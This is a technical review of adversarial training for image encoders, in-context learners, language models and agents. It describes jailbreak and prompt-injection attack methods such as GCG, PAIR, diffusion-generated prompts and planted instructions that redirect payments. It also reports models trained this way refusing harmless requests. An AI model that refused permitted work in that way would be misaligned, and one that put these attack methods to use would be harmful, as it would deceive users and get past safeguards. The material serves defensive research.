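Developers can also leave the encoder's weights unchanged and make an adjustment for each input, for example by cleaning the image or tuning the captions that CLIP compares it with. This cannot damage the encoder, and developers can add it to a system that is already running. However, it requires extra computation for every image, and it is hard to test because an attack has to take the adjustment into account. Early tests of DiffPure, for example, greatly overestimated its robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning adds no computation when the system is in use, and developers can test it with ordinary gradient attacks.

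ZePAD's confidence weighting is a simple adjustment of this kind, and it contributes little. On CIFAR-10, weighting the three branches equally gave an average accuracy of 75.8% under attack, compared with 77.7% for the confidence weights. Weights based on entropy, another measure of how certain a prediction is, reduced accuracy to 25.8%, presumably because they gave more weight to a branch that the attack had made confidently wrong. An attacker who knew about the confidence weights could try to cause the same failure deliberately.

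### Learning a new task from examples

The experiments so far adapt a hardened encoder by attaching it to another network, usually a trained one. Large models can also adapt through in-context learning, in which the model infers a new task from a few solved examples in its input, without any change to its weights. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, works this way. If a developer adversarially pretrained such a model on many tasks, would it also be robust on an unseen task, given only clean examples?

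Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proved that a very simple model can be. They studied a transformer with one layer of linear attention. The input holds N examples, each consisting of a list of d features xₙ and a label yₙ of +1 or −1, followed by a query q whose label is missing. Write zₙ for an example with its label attached and z_q for the query with a zero in place of the label. The output is

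(1/N) Σₙ (p · zₙ)(zₙᵀ Q z_q),

and its sign is the predicted label. The matrix Q determines how the network compares the query with each example, and the vector p determines what each example contributes. An ordinary transformer would put the comparisons through a nonlinear function called softmax, and would have many such layers with other components between them.

In one simple setting of p and Q, each example contributes its label multiplied by the match between its features and the query's. The network then acts as a linear classifier whose weight on feature i is the average, over the examples, of the label yₙ times that feature. The stronger a feature is in the examples, the larger its weight.

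Suppose a task has one strong feature that equals the label and 100 weak features that average 0.05 times the label, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. A classifier that weights all features equally has an average margin of 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 on clean data. The attack reduces this by 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 to −4.1, so the classifier is wrong on average. The in-context weights are 1 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. With these weights, the average clean margin is 1 + 100 × 0.05² = 1.25, and the attack reduces it by 0.1 × (1 + 100 × 0.05) = 0.6 to 0.65.

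A fixed linear classifier could also withstand this attack by using only the strong feature, but it would use the wrong feature if the strong one were in a different position in the next task. The transformer finds the new position from the examples, without any change to p and Q.

Kumano and colleagues pretrain the transformer on d tasks of this sort, each with the strong feature in a different position. They keep the examples clean and attack only the query. They find the weights that minimise the worst-case loss over all these tasks, and show that the resulting model resists attacks on a much wider class of new tasks, which may have several strong features and some irrelevant ones. The protection fails if the weak features vastly outnumber the strong ones. In the example above, each additional weak feature lowers the margin under attack by 0.0025, so the attack would succeed with more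 than 360 of them.

They also found that the adversarially pretrained transformer has lower clean accuracy than an ordinarily pretrained one and needs more examples in its input to reach the same clean accuracy. Adversarial training of image classifiers has similar drawbacks.

The guarantee is about the average margin, which can be positive even when accuracy is low. If one input in ten has a margin of +10 and the others have −1, the average is +0.1 but the model is right only 10% of the time. The theory also assumes that useful features have only two levels of strength. Kumano and colleagues found that MNIST roughly fits their assumptions, with typical strengths of about 0.2 and 0.01 after preprocessing, but they acknowledge that real features range gradually from strong to weak.

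An attacker might also alter the examples instead of the query. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, using transformers that predict a number. An attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer produce any output by changing one example's label enough, because the output depends linearly on each label. Adversarial training made eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture more robust to altered examples. Longer inputs helped when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

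### Why ordinary pretraining is not enough

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extends the theory to deeper networks and removes the restriction to two levels of strength. It also gives guarantees about the error rate instead of the average margin.

In this version, the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, and the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. All tasks share the same mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. But each task rotates both clouds together at random, so the model must infer from the examples which directions matter. The attacker can move the query a limited ℓ2 distance.

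When the rotation is known, the best possible classifier under attack is linear, with weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. If the features vary independently, the weight on feature i is its mean divided by its variance plus τ. Without an attack, a weak feature gets a large weight if it hardly varies. As τ grows, the variance matters less and the weights depend more on how strong each feature is.

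Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best weights for clean data are 1 and 10. An attacker who can move the input by 0.51 makes τ equal to 1, and the best weights become 0.5 and about 0.1.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| Best under attack | 84.6% | 69.1% |

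Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining leads to the second kind of classifier. If the network has enough layers, its error rate under attack on a new task exceeds the lowest possible rate by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√T + 1/N,

where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of examples in the input. The developer has to increase both, because more examples can't make up for too few tasks. The depth matters because each layer can apply the covariance matrix once more, which lets the network build more complicated weights. A number of layers equal to the number of different variances among the informative directions is always enough. The example above would need two.

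Ordinary pretraining produces the first kind of classifier, even with unlimited tasks and examples, because more data only brings the network closer to the best weights for clean inputs. Those weights point in a different direction from the best weights under attack, unless all informative directions have the same variance. In that case, ordinary pretraining is already optimal. Otherwise, robustness has to be part of the training objective for this family of tasks.

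Simulations agree with the proofs. With 100 features, ten different variances and 40,000 pretraining tasks, an adversarially pretrained ten-layer network came very close to the lowest possible error rate, while an ordinarily pretrained network of the same depth stayed far from it. A weak attack can't explain this result, because the output of these networks is a linear function of the query, which lets a tester compute the worst change exactly.

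Both drawbacks described in the earlier paper also reappear. Clean accuracy is lower even with unlimited data, as in the table. Ordinary prediction needs only one example to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error rate, but robust prediction needs a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of features. A hundredfold increase in features therefore requires about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth in the training data that robust classifiers need.

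Kumano used AI tools to formulate some of the claims and help write the proofs, and reports checking every proof. The paper is so recent that few other people can have checked them.

### How close the theory comes to real models

A small experiment on photographs gives mixed support. Kumano pretrained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to tell two classes of images apart, then tested them on classes not used in training.

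| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining roughly doubled accuracy under attack in one case and more than doubled it in the other. However, each task had only two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% with or without an attack. The Tiny ImageNet result is barely better than that. The Caltech-256 result is clearer evidence that some robustness carried over to new classes.

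The networks in the proofs are far simpler than any foundation model. They lack softmax and the other nonlinear components that make deep networks powerful, they separate only two classes, and every new task is a rotated copy of the ones in pretraining. Real tasks differ in less orderly ways. This seems to matter, because in the ZePAD results, a single round of hardening on CIFAR-10 protected much less on house numbers than on similar photographs. Kumano notes that nobody knows whether adversarial pretraining would be useful at the scale of modern foundation models.

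The theory doesn't directly explain why LLaVA inherits robustness from FARE either. FARE's encoder doesn't learn from examples in the input, and it protects LLaVA because its embeddings change little when an image is attacked. The closest practical counterparts to Kumano's networks are the table models TabPFN and TabICL. Djilani and colleagues defended these models by altering the context records for each task. Attacking the queries during pretraining instead would test whether one round of adversarial training can protect the models on tasks the developer has never seen.

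## Does adversarial training make language models harder to misuse?

Adversarial training protects language models well against attacks like those used in training, but much less well against others. In one comparison using Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, three versions of adversarial training cut a standard attack's success rate from 39% to 4–9%. A newer attack still succeeded on 77–94% of harmful requests. The training also makes models refuse more harmless requests and can make their answers much worse.

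### Why the inner search is hard

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used automatic jailbreak attack, takes a harmful request x and looks for a string of extra tokens s that minimises

−log p(t | x, s),

where t is the reply the attacker wants and p is the probability that the model gives it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) This resembles a targeted attack on an image, but tokens can't change by a tiny amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Gradients can suggest promising swaps, but the program still has to try them out on the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that GCG needed 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to find one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters.

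Text also has no natural equivalent of ε. In image training, the alteration has to be small so that the original label stays correct. A harmful request should be refused however it is worded, so an attacker has no reason to stay close to the original wording. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompts as triggers for harmful replies, not as inputs whose meaning has to be preserved. An attacker can translate a request into another language or put it in the past tense, and no simple measure of distance covers all such changes without also covering harmless requests.

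### Training on searched prompts

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, reduces the compute needed for the search by reusing earlier results. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. For each weight update, it draws eight, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains on the improved prompts. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the prompts varied. A full search for all eight prompts at each of the 500 updates would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas R2D2 took 128.

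For each attacked prompt x′, the model's weights change to reduce

−log(1 − p(t | x′)) − log p(r | x′),

where r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third term trains the model on ordinary conversations, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

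### Moving the search to embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search over tokens in the same way as the earlier defences for text classifiers, by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), looks for changes δ that maximise

log p(t | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i,

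where E(x) is the list of the request's embeddings. The budget is 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, and the search takes ten gradient steps. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. Training then favours a refusal over the harmful reply, much as in R2D2, with ordinary conversations mixed in.

This method takes far less computation than R2D2. One attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570, and one weight update took 3.2 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 1,568 seconds. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation.

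They also propose a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations. Let h be the logarithm of how much the odds of a refusal over the harmful reply, measured under attack, exceed the original model's odds without an attack. CAPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

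Training on embeddings protected against attacks made of real text. After CAPO training, none of the three attacks in the main test succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate for any one attack could be as high as about 7%. After CAT training, PAIR still often succeeded against two of the five models.

The inner search for attacks seems to be essential, since fine-tuning Gemma, a small model from Google, with the same loss but no attack made it no more robust. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under GCG at 0.99, although the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this figure comes from only about four models.

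### Why might this protect against changed words?

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Like Kumano and colleagues, Fu and Wang study a one-layer linear transformer that learns from the examples in its input. In their setup, the model predicts a number, and a matrix W turns each example's features into an embedding.

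If an attacker changes an example by δ, its embedding changes by Wδ. The singular values σᵢ of W measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, so Wδ is at most σ_max times as long as δ, where σ_max is the largest singular value. A model that withstands every embedding change up to length ε therefore also withstands every input change up to length ε/σ_max.

Fu and Wang train the model against embedding changes of up to ε, then let an attacker change the last M of the N examples by up to ρ each. This is meant to resemble a jailbreak suffix. They prove that, apart from constant factors, the expected error under attack is at most

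(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The bound falls as ε grows and rises with the length of the suffix. It is also lower when the singular values are similar. Suppose there are two and the suffix term is negligible. If both are 1, the fraction is 2 without adversarial training and 1 with ε = 1. If they are 2 and 0.5, it is 257 without adversarial training and about 15 with ε = 1.

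Fu and Wang's theory, like Kumano's, covers networks far simpler than real language models, and its networks predict numbers instead of text. To get an exact solution, they also replace the training loss with an upper bound and assume a particular starting point for the weights. Their attacker slightly changes existing examples, whereas a real suffix adds new tokens, whose embeddings can come from anywhere in the vocabulary.

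The constant also hides the fact that, for a fixed W, a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero, as the formula for the trained model shows. Such a model is hard to manipulate because its output barely depends on its input, like a chatbot that refuses every request. So the bound helps explain why embedding training improves robustness, but it doesn't show that the model stays useful.

Fu and Wang used the theory to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. They measured answer quality by how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. For Vicuna-7B, this win rate was 65% with ER-CAT and 37% with CAT, but the PAIR attack also succeeded more often against the ER-CAT model (16.0% compared with 7.8%). For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate was lower with ER-CAT (30%) than with CAT (46%).

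These results are weak evidence for the theory. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss one fifth as much weight as CAT did, which could alone explain its better answers. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference, and the reported tests don't include a strength of zero.

### Attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network. It adds a vector to the activations of one or more hidden layers, and the model learns to behave well despite it. Casper and colleagues introduced an untargeted version in 2024, in which the attack simply raises the training loss. Sheshadri and colleagues then made the attack aim at a particular harmful reply, as in CAT. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write the altered activation as

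h′ = h + λ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the direction of the attack and λ is its strength.

Another version, ReFAT, computes v without a search, by subtracting the average activation for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones. Adding v to a harmful prompt's activation makes later layers process it as harmless, which can suppress the refusal. ReFAT trains the model to refuse even when v is added.

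Results for latent training have varied widely. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) compared two versions on Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training. One cut GCG's success rate from 85% to 45%, but at least one of seven attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. The other lowered that figure to 52.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Latent training worked better on Llama 3 8B. At least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests against a publicly released latent-trained version, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 90% for the original model.

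### Combining rewritten prompts with embedding attacks

CAT searches close to the original wording of each request, so it may miss requests worded very differently. Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, first paraphrases the request and then attacks the paraphrase's embeddings. The perturbation set is

{r + δ : r is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Paraphrases take little computation to generate, and the gradient search covers the area around each one. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The "any attack" column counts the model as failing on a request if at least one of seven attacks got a harmful reply. XSTest is a set of requests that look harmful but aren't.

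| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Any attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Latent, first version | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent, second version | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
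| Paraphrases or embedding attacks | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases and training on embedding attacks protect against different attacks, and a model trained on both was far more robust than one trained on either alone. MixAT applies embedding attacks to the paraphrases, which also left the model more willing to answer harmless requests than alternating between the two kinds of training did. Adding GCG prompts to the training halved the remaining failures but took eight times as much computation.

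Rankings based on 40 requests can be unreliable, because each request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points and attack programs differ. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, but Dékány and colleagues found almost the reverse.

### A new attack that breaks the earlier methods

Even the combined training did not protect against a large class of prompts. Hu and colleagues tested models with an attack based on a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model generates prompts that might plausibly have come before it. These prompts are fairly natural, vary widely, and often work on several models. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The "random variations" attack makes many random changes to the prompt, and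 "any attack" also includes repeating the original request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
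| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two errors in adversarial training. The first is failing to find the worst small change to a training prompt, and the second is training on prompts that don't represent what people might write. Earlier methods addressed the first and neglected the second, which is probably much larger for language than for photographs.

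Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both. For each of 100 harmful requests, it generates 1,000 prompts with the diffusion model, keeps the 16 that work best against the model being trained, and runs CAT on those. The embedding attack has no ε and is limited only by its number of steps. The table shows that training on generated prompts alone leaves the model vulnerable to random variations, and that CAT alone doesn't protect against generated prompts.

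The quality of the prompts matters more than their number. In a separate test, training on 16 generated prompts per request instead of one cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. But training on the 16 least effective prompts gave worse protection than training on a single effective one.

DAT's lead is less general than the "any attack" column suggests. Its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the decisive attack, though they were for different requests. Against GCG and PAIR, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the older methods have a serious weakness than that DAT has fixed it. Natural prompts produced in another way might get past DAT too.

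### Giving difficult examples more weight

The methods so far average the loss over all attacked prompts, so a few severe failures can get lost among many successes. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) presented in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the attack and changes only the averaging. It minimises

λη + (λ + κ) log E[exp(L/(λ + κ))],

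where L is the loss on one attacked prompt. The setting η limits how far the weights on the prompts may move from equal weights, κ keeps the calculation stable, and the program adjusts λ during training.

Suppose four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The prompt with a loss of 5 gets 29% of the weight when λ + κ = 20, close to an equal share of 25%, and 71% when λ + κ = 2.

WARDEN helped most where the original method still failed often. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% with CAPO to 20.6% and hardly changed the model's usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model then answered only 47.5% of 40 simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

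Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Adding one version of WARDEN to CAT on Llama 3 8B reduced the average attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%. But the rate for the publicly released CAT model was 1.25% in the same tests, so two CAT training runs differed by more than the improvement from adding WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that giving known prompts different weights doesn't guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

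### Training against many kinds of harmful reply

Most of these methods push the model towards a fixed harmful reply. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the training attacks too similar to one another, whereas real jailbreaks can produce role play, computer code or text in another language. Their method searches for 64 directions to add to an early layer, without using a target reply, and measures the average shift each one causes in a later layer's activations. These shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the attack maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

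The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are both large and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, it is √2 (about 1.41) if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under every direction, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

The table gives each model's average harmfulness score over seven attacks, calculated from the individual scores Chen and colleagues report. The score runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The table also shows how often the models refused OR-Bench requests that are harmless but look similar to harmful ones.

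| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, harm | Qwen2.5 7B, refusals | Llama 3 8B, harm | Llama 3 8B, refusals | Mistral-7B, harm | Mistral-7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Latent, fixed target | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

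Much of the gain was against an attack that hides requests in code, which the other methods did little to stop. The variety of training directions seems to explain the gain. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, while training on one targeted direction did worse. Fine-tuning on refusals without any attack gave the lowest training loss but poor robustness.

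The refusal rates may look better than they would on other harmless requests, because the training data included 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, though not the ones in the test. The seven attacks also leave out Hu and colleagues' generated prompts and any attack designed specifically for this defence. Testing an attack of the second kind would be informative, because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke Circuit Breakers, another defence that trains a model's hidden layers, in every case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed vector to a layer explores only simple changes near the model's normal activations, and that real jailbreaks probably have more complicated effects.

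Finding one direction took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted latent training, because the program searches for all 64 directions at once. The search therefore needs about 64 times as much memory for activations.

### What the model loses

Common benchmarks can fail to detect the main drawback of this training, which is that models refuse harmless requests. R2D2 reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only 0.1 points, but the model answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests in Dékány and colleagues' tests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands. It answered politely phrased requests more often, including harmful ones, so it had partly learned to recognise a style of writing instead of harm.

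MMLU scores did not show this because testers usually run the benchmark without the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message in a conversation. The model refused far more often with the template than without it, so a developer who tests safety with the template and ability without it is in effect testing the model in two different modes.

CAT avoided most refusals of simple requests but did worse on requests that merely look harmful. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT answered 85% of the simple requests and 40% of those in XSTest, compared with 100% and 98% for the original model. (Hu and colleagues' XSTest figures are lower even for the original model, so scores from the two projects can't be compared directly.)

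Answer quality can also fall sharply. In Fu and Wang's tests, CAT cut the win rate from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B and from 86% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral became much harder to attack, with GCG's success rate falling from 74.6% to 7.4%, but for most uses that gain would not justify the loss in quality.

Developers can preserve more of a model's abilities by using a smaller ε or giving more weight to ordinary conversations, but this gives less protection. Hu and colleagues varied such settings for DAT and found that even when a DAT-trained model answered almost as many XSTest requests as the original model, it withstood generated prompts about as well as models trained with earlier methods at their usual settings.

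### Does a larger model help?

Size alone doesn't seem to make language models harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter much more than size.

However, models with the same attack success rate can pose different risks. Mazeika and colleagues count most attacks as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if it does it badly. A larger model that complies equally often may give the attacker much more useful help.

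These models had only ordinary safety training, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models benefit more from adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models with 70 billion parameters, and the largest model in Dékany and colleagues' experiments had 32 billion. The same gains and losses may not appear in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

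## Does adversarial training keep language-model agents from obeying planted instructions?

Adversarial training makes agents obey planted instructions much less often, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. A set of planted instructions that worked 92% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had adversarially trained. But when testers computed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. Researchers have since trained small open models to resist repeated attacks, which hijacked them on at most 10% of tasks, but the test included only 40 tasks.

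### Refusing is also a failure

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the monthly rent payment, but an attacker has edited the letter to include an instruction to send money to a different account. This is an indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request is harmful, so the model can refuse. Here the request is legitimate, so the agent has to find the new rent in the letter and ignore the added instruction. If it stops when it sees something suspicious, the attack fails, but the user still pays the old rent.

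Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against planted instructions, because these may be harmless in themselves. Sending an email, for example, is wrong only if the user didn't want it sent. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that even a perfectly safe model could obey such an instruction.

These attacks are also harder to compute than jailbreaks. Many jailbreak attacks aim for a reply that begins by agreeing, and the rest tends to follow. A planted instruction usually has to produce one exact tool call, with the right recipient and the right data, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that a model can become more willing to comply without making the right call. The attacker also doesn't know in advance what the user will ask or what private data the agent will have seen. Shi and colleagues therefore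 describe the attacker's aim as finding a text a that maximises

E[S(M(u, d, a), d)],

where u is the user's request, d is the private data, M is the agent's output, and S is 1 if that output sends d to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The average runs over many requests and many pieces of data, as it runs over many images for a universal perturbation. An attacker who finds one text that works widely can send it to thousands of people.

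Planted instructions suit adversarial training well in one respect, because the right action is usually whatever the agent would have done without the planted text, no matter what the attacker writes. A developer can therefore generate correct answers automatically by running the model on the clean input. But the line between data and instructions isn't always sharp. If a user asks an agent to adjust a payment based on a landlord's letter, the letter should change the amount of that payment and nothing else.

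Because an agent can fail in two ways, researchers report three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the planted task.
- Completion under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent finishes the user's task.
- Clean completion is the share of tasks that the agent finishes when nobody attacks it.

An agent can carry out both tasks in the same run, so the first two figures can add up to more than 100%.

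A defence should be judged on how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) protected Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. The detector reduced one attack's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, and the agent completed 63.92% of its tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 16.19% of its tasks because the detector discarded data it needed.

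Most of the tests below use AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat accounts. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that include an attack. The planted text sits where an outsider could put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary software then checks the outcome, such as whether money has left the account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model to judge success.

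### Training on simple injections

Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs sent commands and data to them as a single string. Programmers solved it by sending the two separately. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, applied the same idea to language models. Their software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any such markers from the data. A database enforces the separation, but a language model has to learn it. StruQ therefore adds a second instruction to the data section of many training examples and minimises

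−log p(y⁺ | x′),

where x′ is the input with the planted instruction and y⁺ is the right answer to the real one.

On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. The success rate of TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the planted text and drops the least promising versions, fell from 97% to 9%. GCG, the gradient-guided search also used for jailbreaks, still succeeded 58% of the time.

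Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that the StruQ loss trains the model to give the right reply but not to avoid the one the attacker wants. In a classifier with a few classes, raising the probability of the right class lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A language model has so many possible replies that making the right one, y⁺, more likely may hardly affect the probability of the attacker's, y⁻. SecAlign therefore also trains the model against y⁻. It uses the same preference loss as AdPO, which rewards the model for making y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was before training, but here both replies answer the same attacked input. The planted instruction comes from another example in the training data, and that example's answer serves as y⁻.

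Training on both replies made a large difference. The table shows the success rate of the strongest of three automated attacks, all of which had access to the model's weights.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

The test was fairly narrow. It used 208 short texts, each ending with the same planted instruction, and an attack counted as successful if the reply began with one particular word.

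Neither method is adversarial training in the strict sense, because neither searches for the most effective planted text during training. GCG is too slow to run at that stage, so Chen and colleagues prepare all the attacked examples beforehand by inserting an instruction in one of two simple ways. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes later attacks that exploit this gap, using knowledge of the model's architecture to break fine-tuned defences of this kind.

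SecAlign also impairs agents, which its original tests didn't include. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested variants of it on Llama 3.3 70B using AgentDojo.

| Position of planted text in training | Source of training answers | Clean completion | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| Always at the end | The model itself | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0% |
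| Varied | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 7.7% |
| Varied | The model itself | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

The agents with 0% attack success rates finished hardly any tasks. When the planted instruction always came last in training, the model learned to ignore the last instruction in any message. An agent's input often begins with the developer's general rules and ends with the user's request, so the trained model ignored the request and wrote nothing. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data prevented this.

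The choice of training answers mattered just as much. If they come from another model, training partly teaches the agent to imitate that model's style. Meta-SecAlign instead uses the original model's answers to the real instruction and the planted one, each given separately. The resulting agent completed far more tasks than the original model in tests without attacks, so resistance to attacks can't explain that gain.

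Adaptive attacks still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests and 21.88% of the time in *Learning to Inject*.

### Rewarding the agent for finishing the right task

An agent works in many steps, and a developer can instead reward it for the outcome. Let U be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and P be 1 if it carries out the planted one, with 0 otherwise. The reward is

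U × (1 − P).

An agent that refuses to continue gets a reward of 0, just like one that obeys the attacker. Training runs the agent several times on the same task and makes the actions in runs with above-average reward more likely. If two of six runs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the two successful runs get a weight of (1 − 1/3)/0.47 = 1.41 and the other four get −0.71.

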